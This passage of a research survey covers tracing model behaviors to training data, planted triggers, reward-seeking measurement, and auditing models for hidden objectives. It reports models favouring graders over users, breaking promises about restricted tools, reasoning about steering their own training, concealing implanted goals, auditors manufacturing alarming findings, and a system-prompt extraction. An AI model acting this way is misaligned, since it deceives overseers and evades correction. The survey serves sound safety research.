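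They checked the scores by changing the data and repeating DPO:

| Change to the 378,000 pairs | Reduction in harmful answers |
| --- | --- |
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with an answer from any of four writer models | 84% |

Scoring the dataset with the probe cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for an LLM judge. The probe also gave the largest reduction in the behavior when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, although the other two methods did better when the researchers removed the fewest pairs.

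In most of the highest-scoring pairs, the chosen answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. GPT-4o had graded the answers using a rubric, and the top-graded answer became the chosen one. With the feedback records, an investigator could re-score these pairs and test whether the rubric gave too much credit for following formatting instructions.

The 84% in the last row of the table is the best of four results, since four ways of ranking the 20 writer models each picked a different set to remove. If all 20 models wrote equally many answers, removing four models would also discard about 37% of the pairs, compared with 8% in the first row.

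*Concept Influence* (2026) helps explain why probes can work without gradients. It shows that simple probe scores are a first-order approximation of influence functions that target an internal concept. The probes perform about as well as these influence functions and run more than ten times faster.

### Why reinforcement learning is harder

A preference dataset stays the same during training, but in reinforcement learning the policy generates its own data. Removing one rollout changes the next update, and the changed policy then generates different rollouts. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separates a rollout's effect on later weight updates from its effect on which data the policy generates. It also shows that short-term effects can be misleading. In a simulated moon landing, some training samples looked harmful over one round of training but helped over several.

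Tracing is also difficult because one reward covers a whole answer. If a 500-token answer contains a 5-token habit, GRPO gives all 500 tokens the same advantage, so the gradient for that rollout mostly reflects the other 495.

### A planted trigger

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tests attribution on a behavior with a known cause. Its test system, BehaviorTrace, teaches a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to respond to the made-up word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". The model first learned the association from ten supervised examples, then trained with GRPO for 1,000 steps in groups of four rollouts. During the first 200 steps, half of the rollouts were eligible for an 8-point bonus if they contained QZXBT. A good attribution method should pick out the rollouts that got the bonus.

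Nautiyal repeated the run with three random seeds. On 20 test prompts containing "frobnitz", the final models wrote QZXBT 20, 8 and 14 times, so the strength of the behavior varied a lot with otherwise identical settings.

Retraining without the bonus rollouts reduced the number of test prompts that produced QZXBT by 7, 3 and 6 on the three seeds, while removing equally many other rollouts made no difference on any seed. However, these retraining runs used an earlier, closely matched setup in which the bonus lasted throughout training, and Nautiyal did not repeat them for the main runs.

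The first attribution test used one gradient per training step and ranked the steps. The table shows what share of the top-ranked rollouts had received the bonus.

| Ranking method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best method aimed at QZXBT | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Random | 0.087 | 0.100 | 0.081 |
| Best possible with one gradient per step | 0.582 | 0.572 | 0.551 |

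The targeted methods' results are less impressive when compared with those of gradient size, which contains no information about QZXBT. Gradient size works because a group of rollouts with equal rewards contributes nothing to a GRPO update, while a bonus for one rollout makes the rewards differ. Steps with bonuses therefore tend to have larger gradients, as would steps where the rewards varied for any other reason. When Nautiyal looked only at early steps that had changed the model, every method was within about 0.03 of chance.

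Nautiyal then calculated a separate gradient for each rollout, using new rollouts from checkpoints saved at step 100 because the training logs had kept only hashes of the original text. Between 82% and 93% of the new rollouts contained QZXBT, so one without the word was unusual for the model. Ranking rollouts by the probability the model assigned to their text predicted the presence of QZXBT at least as well as any gradient method.

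After adjusting for this, the results depended on the seed. These figures give the probability that a measure ranks a rollout with QZXBT above one without it from the same group, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Measure | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient direction | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Gradient size | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |

Direction looked useless in the seed 0 run but looked like the only measure that worked in the seed 1 run. The seed 1 result was also unstable, as direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526 with fresh rollouts from the same checkpoint.

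One signal was consistent across all three seeds. The gradient of the QZXBT tokens alone had a positive cosine similarity with a target built from QZXBT in the model's real responses (0.230, 0.114 and 0.295). When the target was instead built by inserting QZXBT at the start of a reply, the cosines were −0.027, 0.002 and −0.111. Investigators should therefore build the target from real occurrences of the behavior.

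This approach is promising for tracing habits that involve particular words, such as "goblins". But the investigator has to know which tokens to examine, and those are hard to identify for a habit such as flattery. The experiment also covers only one small model and one planted word, so it doesn't show that attribution fails in every RL run.

BehaviorTrace also shows that attribution needs the checkpoints and the rollout text, from which an investigator can recalculate any gradient later. Keeping these takes less space than storing the gradient summaries. Each summary had 65,536 numbers, or about 262 kilobytes at four bytes each, so storing one for every rollout in a run with 8.19 million rollouts would take about 2.1 terabytes.

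Records should also cover the code that calculates the gradients. An early version covered only the first 65,536 weights, which left out those for the trigger tokens. Nautiyal also excluded a run that had resumed from an old checkpoint without warning and mixed records from two runs. Comparing the number of rollouts with the number expected from the settings helped catch the problem.

### More favorable results

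Other researchers have successfully used similar scores to choose which rollouts to train on. Hu and colleagues used PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a second model to predict future reward. After each round of data collection, they scored every record by whether it would push the policy toward higher reward, then discarded some of those with negative scores.

In games and simulated control tasks, Hu and colleagues' method needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds to match ordinary training. When they used it to make a language model less toxic, total running time fell to about a quarter. Removing records at random gave worse results than ordinary training, so the improvement depended on using the scores to choose which records to remove. In one simple game, the records with the worst scores often had advantages with the wrong sign, so training was rewarding bad moves. An investigator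 looking for faulty feedback would want to find these records.

*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) applies the idea to reasoning problems. The method compares each rollout's gradient with the gradient from a set of good worked solutions, drops rollouts whose gradients point the other way and gives more weight to the best of the rest. It beat the baselines by a statistically significant margin in 36 of 45 comparisons. Among rollouts with correct answers, the rejected ones more often contained flawed or nonsensical reasoning, which a reward based only on the final answer would miss.

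Neither experiment tested whether removing a high-scoring rollout would remove a particular behavior. A filter can improve training even if it discards many good rollouts, as long as it discards bad ones more often than chance would, but an investigator who attributes a behavior to a rollout has to be right about that rollout. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't clearly show what would have happened without a given record. The scores also cover only one round of training, while a habit may develop over hundreds of rounds.

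Liu and colleagues tested their RL-IF scores against actual retraining on two simulated robots. The scores had rank correlations of 0.19 and 0.22 with the measured effects of removing groups of samples, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in ranks. Filtering with a simplified version of the scores still cut the rollouts needed by an average of 42.8%, so scores that explain very little of this variation can be good enough for filtering.

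*Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning* reports a strong correlation with retraining, but it kept the later rollouts fixed when it removed an example, which is closer to the supervised problem the formulas were designed for. In Liu and colleagues' test, the retrained policies generated new rollouts. The correlations were much lower, perhaps partly because a score calculated from the original run can't predict the random variation in those rollouts.

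### Choosing between examples and sources

Suppose a behavior becomes 20 percentage points more common, and the attribution score for each example has a random error of 0.01 points. If 100 examples contributed equally to the increase, each added 0.2 points, which is 20 times the error and easy to find. If 100,000 examples contributed equally, each added only 0.0002 points, which is too small to distinguish from the error.

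But if all 100,000 examples came from one teacher model, the investigator could average their scores. If the errors were independent, the average would have an error of about 0.00003 points, so an effect of 0.0002 points would stand out. Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors, such as the effect of gradient size in BehaviorTrace, so the investigator should confirm the result by retraining without those examples.

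Example-level tracing worked for Olmo 2's harmful answers because their cause was concentrated enough. The cause of Olmo 3's sycophancy was spread too widely over the preference data for tracing to work, and comparing the two teacher models explained it better.

A forum post, *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, describes similar difficulties with supervised fine-tuning. The researchers trained an inexpensive version of Olmo 3 and tried to remove several of its habits by filtering out documents chosen with gradient methods, probes and LLM judges. For most habits, no method did better than removing random documents. Fewer than 0.2% of documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the data did not reduce how often the model produced "Your feelings are valid".

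The same methods worked on a mixture of risky financial advice and ordinary chat data. Training on the mixture made the model misbehave in 18.7% of answers to unrelated questions. Removing half of the documents at random reduced that to 13.9%, while removing the half that a probe ranked highest reduced it to 2.7%. With an LLM judge's ranking, the rate fell to zero.

The researchers also found that training on coding problems alone reproduced most of the habits they had failed to filter out. Their best guess is that fine-tuning brings out an assistant-like character the model had already learned. If so, neither individual fine-tuning documents nor their sources would explain much.

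These results suggest a way to choose:

| Finding | Where to look next |
| --- | --- |
| Removing top-scoring examples works much better than removing random ones | Individual examples, then the judge or rubric behind their labels |
| Removing them works no better, but the behavior depends on which teacher or dataset the developer uses | Sources |
| Very different parts of the data all produce the behavior | Earlier training |

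The comparison with random removal should come first because it needs only two retraining runs besides the original, plus repeats with other seeds. But retraining on small samples can give misleading results, as it would have for Olmo 3's sycophancy.

For preference data, the sources to compare are usually the models that wrote the answers, while in reinforcement learning they are the rewards, judges and training environments. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. For most RL investigations, that is probably a better starting question than which of several million rollouts caused it.

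### The same answer for different reasons

Even perfect attribution would trace a behavior to a rewarded answer without explaining why the policy gave that answer. A policy may write a certain kind of code because the user wants it or because it predicts the grader will reward it. The text, score and rubric would be the same in both cases, but the policies could behave differently under another grader.

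*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines *reward-seeking* as basing behavior on beliefs about what a grader rewards. In one test, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

To measure reward-seeking, the researchers fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy learns that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to write loops in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy learns the reverse. The measure is

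$$\text{grader gap} = p_1 - p_2$$

where $p_1$ is how often the first copy writes list comprehensions and $p_2$ is how often the second does. If the rates were 80% and 30%, the gap would be 50 points. A model that followed users instead would have a negative gap.

The researchers tested checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed near zero. To check the measure, they applied it to a model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit its rewards. That model's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

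A test of honesty showed the same pattern. A model had to promise not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. Beliefs about what the grader rewarded had far more effect on whether the late checkpoint kept its promise than on whether the early one did. If training had rewarded the late checkpoint for keeping its promise, the update might have strengthened its honesty or only its tendency to work out what the grader wanted, and the feedback record would look the same in both cases.

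Investigators can run this test on checkpoints saved at different points in training, but it measures a policy's general tendency and can't explain a single rollout. The policy's written reasoning may help explain one, although Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can act on beliefs about its grader without stating them. The reasoning can also be hard to interpret. OpenAI reports that by the end of capabilities training, some models reasoned about oversight so elaborately that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in training.

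Some models also reason about how training could change them. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) examined transcripts of ordinary evaluations of a successor to GLM-5. The model sometimes reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced and become more likely later, even though nothing in the task mentioned training. In their examples, it seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted, but a model could protect bad goals in the same way.

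If a policy chooses an answer partly to influence its next update, attribution could correctly trace a later behavior to that rollout but miss the earlier tendency that produced the rollout. Højmark and Newman found such reasoning in evaluations of GLM-5.3, and they guess that it grew out of reward-seeking and reasoning about oversight during reinforcement learning. Because they found it in evaluations, it is unclear whether this reasoning affected any rollouts used in training. To find out, the developer would have to search both the private reasoning and the answers in its stored training rollouts.

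## Inferring the training signal when records are missing

The tracing methods described so far need material that the developer kept, such as rollouts, scores and checkpoints. An outsider may have only a published preference dataset, a downloadable model or a chat window. Researchers have learned a surprising amount about the training signal from each of these, but they can usually identify only one that would explain the evidence, and others might explain it equally well.

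### Principles recovered from preference labels

A preference dataset shows which answer won but rarely why. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, tried to recover the reasons by running Constitutional AI backwards, from labels to principles:

1. A language model reads one labeled pair and suggests principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
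2. The code groups suggestions with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one suggestion from each group, chosen at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair. It votes for the first answer or the second, or marks the principle as irrelevant.
5. The code compares the votes with the labels. It discards principles that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, then ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones. The top few become the recovered constitution.

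A judge then labels pairs using only this constitution, and the fit is the share of its labels that match the originals. On small synthetic datasets that followed three known rules, the fit was 84% to 92%.

The last two steps matter because many early suggestions are useless. For example, when Henneking and Beger (2025) ran the method in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, they got a principle about engaging with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce.

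The match rate needs a baseline because the judge has preferences of its own. If the labels reflect ordinary taste, a judge with no constitution will reproduce many of them. On the human-labeled AlpacaEval dataset, the recovered constitution did no better than having none. Findeis and colleagues therefore also reversed every label, so that the judge had to go against its own preferences to match them. Henneking and Beger used a different control, a constitution of irrelevant principles such as preferring cats to dogs.

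| Labels | Match with recovered principles | Match in the comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | 66% | 27% (no principles) |
| Synthetic, from five known principles | 92–94% | 62.5% (irrelevant principles) |
| UltraFeedback, pairs with a clear winner | 71–76% | 47% (irrelevant principles) |
| Anthropic's harmlessness data | 61% | 57% (irrelevant principles) |

In the last row, which is the closest to ordinary human preference data, the recovered principles beat the irrelevant ones by only about 4 percentage points.

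The synthetic data in the second row allows a more direct test because the true principles are known. Henneking and Beger had a language model rate how similar each recovered constitution was to the true one, from 1 to 10. The true constitution scored only 5.8 against itself, so the scale is crude. The recovered ones scored between 5.0 and 5.4, and the irrelevant one scored 2.2. The version that reproduced 94% of the labels had a similarity of 5.0, while the version that reproduced 93% had 5.4. With 50 test pairs, that one-percentage-point difference amounts to only half a pair, so the match rate couldn't show which constitution was closer to the truth.

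### Later methods

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) identify how answers differ before using the preference labels. They turn both answers in a pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and subtract one from the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then expresses each difference using about four of 32 features. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes that feature in words. Finally, a regression on the labels estimates how much the feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

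The results differ greatly between datasets. In votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's human preference data, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered the win rate by 14 points. A developer who mixed the two datasets could train on contradictory labels without knowing it.

On average, the features achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. One dataset included annotators' written reasons, which allowed a rare independent check. About 60% of those reasons matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

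The part of people's preferences that a reward model can predict but written criteria can't is hard to put into words. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports an attempt to do so with 7,008 stories. A bank of written criteria predicted preferences with a score of 0.667, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers found 194 internal features of a stronger model that tracked what the criteria missed, and turned the twelve strongest into new criteria, such as "immediate in-medias-res opening". Adding all twelve raised the score by 0.007. The new criteria may have described the features badly, since a judge's scores on eleven of the twelve correlated at 0.11 or less with the corresponding feature.

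A list of principles also doesn't include a rule for resolving conflicts between them. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) recovered principles from three datasets with six models. A judge using the recovered principles reproduced 64.5% of new labels on average. A majority vote, with one vote per principle, reproduced 60.7%, and the two methods agreed on only 73.4% of pairs. The judge presumably filled gaps in the list with its own preferences, so some of its accuracy doesn't come from the principles.

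Models also interpret the same principle differently. When two models agreed that a principle applied to a pair of answers, they chose the same one 72% of the time, compared with 80.5% for repeated runs of one model. An outsider who recovered the developer's exact principles would still need to know which model had applied them.

### Two rubrics, one set of labels

Even a perfect match would not show that the recovered principles were the ones used. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume the student wanted small classes, but a preference for names early in the alphabet would explain the choice equally well.

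The same thing can happen with rubrics. In this invented example, Rubric 1 gives 3 points for accuracy and 1 for warmth, while Rubric 2 gives 1 for accuracy and 3 for warmth.

| Pair | Answer A | Answer B | Rubric 1 | Rubric 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (in the dataset) | Accurate, warm | Inaccurate, cold | A wins 4–0 | A wins 4–0 |
| 2 (in the dataset) | Accurate, cold | Inaccurate, cold | A wins 3–0 | A wins 1–0 |
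| 3 (in the dataset) | Accurate, warm | Accurate, cold | A wins 4–3 | A wins 4–1 |
| 4 (outside it) | Accurate, cold | Inaccurate, warm | A wins 3–1 | B wins 3–1 |

The rubrics give identical labels on the dataset, and would on any number of similar pairs, because no answer is better on one criterion and worse on the other. Delta-learning pairs may often have this structure, since a strong model tends to beat a much weaker one on most criteria.

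Testing the trained model wouldn't reveal which rubric the judge had used either. DPO uses only the labels, so training on the three pairs would produce the same model with either rubric. The difference would matter when the developer reused the rubric on pairs like the fourth, where Rubric 2 rewards a warm but false response.

The judge's scores would have settled the question, because the rubrics score pair 2 differently. Scores seem to help with real data too. When Henneking and Beger gave the principle-writing model UltraFeedback's numerical ratings in addition to the labels, the match rose from 73.8% to 76.8%.

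Clifford and colleagues found a real case in which two very different constitutions fit the same data about equally well. They had DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini each recover principles from PRISM, a dataset of preferences from a diverse group of people. DeepSeek's constitution favors answers that show understanding of the user's concern and consider relationships. GPT-4o-mini's favors answers that invite the user to say more and answers with practical advice on managing cash flow. The two constitutions reproduced 65.7% and 66.0% of new labels, respectively.

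A recovered principle can still be a useful warning about what a model may learn. Findeis and colleagues found that a preference for "overly lengthy" answers applied to nearly all of the Chatbot Arena labels and agreed with 57% of those to which it applied. Few voters would say they were rewarding padding, but a model trained on their votes can learn to pad its answers whatever their reasons were.

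Asking human raters why they made a choice is one way to narrow down the explanations. Wojtowicz and colleagues showed people the reasons their method had inferred from each choice and let them correct those reasons, which improved the method's predictions of later choices. For an AI judge, the nearest equivalent is the reasoning it wrote at the time, if anyone stored it.

### A document recovered from Claude

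A model can sometimes recite part of its training data. In late 2025, Richard Weiss was extracting the system prompt of the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 when some replies included a section called "soul_overview". *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) quotes Weiss's account. Weiss first thought the model might have made the section up, but regenerated the reply ten times, and the only change was one missing parenthetical remark. The recovered document was 14,000 tokens long and described Claude's values. Weiss concluded that Anthropic had used it in training.

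The repetition was good evidence that the model had memorized the text, because an invented passage would normally vary more. It was weaker evidence that anyone had chosen the text as a guide to the model's behavior, because a model can also memorize a document that appears many times in its pretraining data. Anthropic's Amanda Askell confirmed that the document was real and that the company had trained Claude on it, including with supervised learning.

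Askell added that the extracted versions were not always completely accurate, though most were faithful. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 is about two and a half times as long as Weiss's version. Some of the extra text may have been new, because Anthropic was still revising the document when Weiss found it, so the difference in length doesn't measure how much Weiss failed to recover. Measuring that would require the edition that Anthropic used to train Opus 4.5.

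This kind of recovery also can't retrieve a principle that appeared only in a judge's prompt, even if the policy follows it perfectly. Asking a model for its principles could therefore reveal the constitution but miss a rubric that influenced its behavior more.

### Auditing a model with a secret

When a model has no text to reproduce, an investigator has to start from its behavior. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could do this with a model whose training history the researchers knew. The researchers trained the model on documents about biases that reward models supposedly have, then trained it to exploit some of those biases. The model also exploited others that appeared only in the documents. They also trained it to conceal its objective.

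Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model, and three of them worked out the objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and search its training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. Because only one team lacked this access, the comparison at best suggests that access helped. But the training data was especially relevant here, because its documents described the biases that the model was exploiting.

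People can't repeat the game once they know the answer, so Anthropic later gave it to an AI agent with chat, interpretability and data-search tools. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the agent succeeded in 13% of attempts and often fixated on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and training-data search were again key to winning. These figures may overstate the agent's ability, since Anthropic had also used the game to develop it.

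Pooling attempts helps, but someone still has to recognize a correct answer among the wrong ones. At a 13% success rate, five independent attempts would include at least one correct answer about half the time.

### Auditing without the training data

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested agents on a much wider range of models, without letting them see any training data. They gave versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They implanted each behavior in two ways:

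- **Chats:** 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- **Documents:** 40,000 documents that describe the model showing the behavior in fictional evaluations.

The researchers then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, which gave 56 models in all. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation, and one correct guess counted as success.

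| Tools | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus continuations of plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus messages that the model writes as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus replies whose opening words are already filled in | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus changes to internal activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

In the three best setups, a second model wrote many varied prompts for the agent to use. When the agent had to write its own, the same techniques worked no better than ordinary chat.

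These techniques can work by making a model reveal what its training data looked like. One of the models gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. When it wrote messages as a user, it invented people who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the agent to compare how the model treated different users, and the agent identified the behavior in at least 14 of 16 runs on two versions of the model.

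Access to the model's internals was less useful. The "honest" model often reported faults it didn't have, and the agent pursued these false leads. Other internal tools helped with some of the easier models.

Agents' success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behavior from documents, and 22.2% of the time on the hardest, which had learned it from chats and had stronger training against confessing. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. A developer's own models could be harder still, because their behaviors arise from a long and varied training process rather than one narrow round of fine-tuning.

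### Training the auditors

Better agents may close some of this gap. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate models whose hidden behavior came from their system prompts. It scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. It also did well on AuditBench's fine-tuned models, which were not in its training.

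Rosu and Wang first tried two rewards that the auditors learned to exploit. One depended on how concerning the findings looked, and the auditor learned to manufacture alarming ones. The other rewarded naming the hidden behavior, and the auditor learned to state conclusions it hadn't established. The researchers got better results when a judge compared two investigations of the same model. To keep false alarms rare, they also had to include models with nothing to find, which made up half of each training batch in the best version.

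An auditor trained on AI feedback also has a provenance problem. Someone relying on its report would want to know what the judge rewarded during the auditor's training, and how often the auditor reports a problem in a model known to be sound.

### One behavior, several histories

AuditBench counts an investigation as successful if the agent names the behavior, but naming it doesn't reveal where it came from. In that benchmark, a flattering model may have learned flattery from chats or documents. The behaviors of Rosu and Wang's models came from a third source, a system prompt, with no extra training. A user flattered by a commercial chatbot often can't rule out any of these three sources.

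Models with different training histories sometimes differ in ways an auditor can detect. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, before the training against confessing, models that had learned from documents admitted their behavior in about 51% of tests, while those that had learned from chats did so in about 9%. In 50 tests, an auditor would expect about 25 confessions from the first kind and four or five from the second, which is enough to tell them apart. After the stronger of the two concealment methods, the rates were about 2% and 1%, so the auditor would expect at most one confession from either kind and could no longer distinguish them this way.

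An outsider who has the training data can test a suspected cause by changing the data. Movva and colleagues did this with the LMArena votes against refusals. They found the examples where voters favored a harmful answer, changed those labels, and trained on the corrected data. The safety score on RewardBench 2 rose by 37%, with no loss in overall performance. This is good evidence that the original labels had taught the model to prefer harmful answers. The voters' motives remain unknown, and some may only have been tired of chatbots that refuse harmless requests.

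## Giving outside auditors the records and checking that they are true

An auditor with full records wouldn't need to infer the training signal from a model's behavior. But a developer may not have to hand the records over, or even make them. And because the developer writes the records, the auditor needs ways to check that they are true.

### What the law requires

The most specific rule is in the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The requirement took effect in August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models released earlier. The summary covers every stage of training, and its section on synthetic data explicitly includes AI feedback. Providers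 must name any models on the market that they used to generate this data and give some information about other models they used, including their own unreleased ones.

Human labels go in a separate section, so readers can see whether a model learned from people, other models or both. But the template doesn't cover judges' prompts, rubrics, the exact mix of data or the role each model played. A summary could list Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B without identifying which one wrote the chosen answers. Blank and colleagues showed that swapping the two models' roles can reverse the effect on the student's sycophancy.

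The template requires even less about preference datasets that someone else has published. A developer reports these with its other public datasets, and has to name only those that exceed 3% of all the public data of that type it used. A dataset of 260,000 pairs at 1,000 tokens per pair has 260 million tokens. If the developer also trained on a trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be about 30 billion tokens, so it could describe the dataset in general terms without naming it.

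The Commission set these limits because it designed the summary mainly to help people exercise legal rights such as copyright, and wanted to protect the details of how providers curate data and train models.

Regulators can see more, because the European Commission's AI Office can request the parts it needs of the documentation form in the transparency chapter of the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). On the form, developers describe how they annotated data, which models and methods generated synthetic data, and what the training optimizes for. The recommended lengths are 300 words for obtaining and selecting data and 400 for the training process, which is enough to name a judge model and describe its job but not to reproduce many prompts. The AI Office can also request additional information it needs for its work, which could in principle include feedback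 records, but only if the developer kept them.

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* requires a more detailed report for models that pose systemic risks, such as loss of control. The report covers the principles the model should follow, how it should prioritize them, and how the developer has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. This last item should reveal whether the model has served as a judge.

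The code doesn't specify how detailed the principles must be. Chan (2026) argues in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* that they need every detail that could significantly affect systemic risk. On that reading, a rule about weapons might need several paragraphs, while a rule about tone might be left out. The code also doesn't require developers to say which version of a principle they used in training. The code is voluntary, but Chan points out that it will serve as a benchmark for companies that haven't signed it.

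US state laws require less. AB 2013, codified as the California Legislature's *California § 3111*, requires developers to disclose whether they used synthetic data generation. They don't have to explain why they used it or name the model that generated the data. For labeled datasets, they must describe the types of labels but not who or what assigned them.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act focus on catastrophic risk, and neither requires developers to record how judges or rubrics shaped a model. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports and to submit summaries of risk assessments, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains that New York replaced much of the RAISE Act's text with language similar to California's.

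Of these three states, only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must hire an auditor every year from 2028. The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, but the audit covers only the law's requirements, chiefly a framework for managing catastrophic risk. An auditor could probably insist on seeing feedback records if the developer had promised in its framework to keep them, but would have a weaker case otherwise. The framework must also address risks from a developer's internal use of its frontier models, which gives an auditor some reason to ask about a frontier model used to judge its successor.

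Most of the records that would help trace a behavior are therefore optional:

| Record | Closest requirement | What the developer can leave out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge's identity | Model names in the EU public summary | Exact version and reasoning setting |
| Judge's prompt and the material it saw | None | Everything |
| Rubrics | A short account of what training optimizes for, in the EU form | Text, weights, authors and edits |
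| Constitution | Principles and priorities, in the EU safety report | Which edition reached training, and how |
| Preference pairs | Models and methods, in the EU form | Which model wrote each answer, and how many |
| Individual judgments, rollouts and training steps | None | Everything |

### What developers publish voluntarily

Some developers disclose more than the law requires. Anthropic's account of how its reward code gained access to its models' private reasoning was unusually candid, but the public could not check it. When the company revised its estimate of the share of episodes affected, outsiders could not do their own count because they did not have the episodes.

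Because Olmo 3's developers published its training data and checkpoints, Blank and colleagues could repeat the model's preference training on different parts of the data, and Yang and colleagues could test its major checkpoints. Neither group needed the developers' permission, and other researchers can repeat both sets of experiments.

An open release can still lack an important record. For example, Tülu 3's release left out which model wrote each answer. Nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the weights of GPT-4.1, which rated nearly half of Olmo 3's preference pairs.

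### Showing that nobody has changed the log

An auditor who gets the records first needs to know whether anyone has edited them since the training run. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a log that makes such edits detectable. Each entry has a hash computed from its own contents and the hash of the entry before it:

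$$h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1})$$

Here $e_i$ is entry $i$, $h_i$ is its hash, and $H$ is the hash function. If someone changes a score in entry 5,000, its hash and every later hash change. An auditor can detect the edit by recalculating the chain.

This works only if the auditor has a trustworthy copy of a later hash. A developer who controls the whole log could change entry 5,000 and recalculate every later hash, or delete the last thousand entries, and the chain would still look valid. Digital signatures don't prevent this if the developer holds the signing key.

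Ojewale and colleagues list external timestamping as one way to strengthen the log, but it is essential for an auditor who doesn't already trust the developer. If the developer sent an outside party one 32-byte hash after each training step, the hashes for a 1,000-step run would total only 32 kilobytes. The developer could then falsify a record without leaving a trace only before sending that step's hash, usually long before anyone knew which records an auditor would care about.

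Sending a hash doesn't reveal the record. Someone could work out a very short field, such as a score from 1 to 10, by hashing every possible value and comparing the results, but the developer can prevent this by appending a secret random number to the field before hashing it.

An auditor needs every entry to recalculate a simple chain, but a hash tree lets the auditor check one record without seeing the others. The developer hashes each record, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains. In the hypothetical run with 8.19 million judgments, each step has 8,192 judgments, so it takes 13 rounds of pairing to reach the step's final hash. To prove that a record belongs to its step, the developer reveals the record and 13 other hashes, which total 416 bytes.

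The log proposed by Ojewale and colleagues also includes human decisions, such as approvals and exceptions to rules, along with who made them and why. For a rubric edit, it could show who approved the change and when it took effect. Their demonstration software records larger events, such as saved checkpoints and completed passes through the data, so a developer would have to add records of individual judgments. They leave how auditors would use such logs in practice to future research.

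### Re-running the judge

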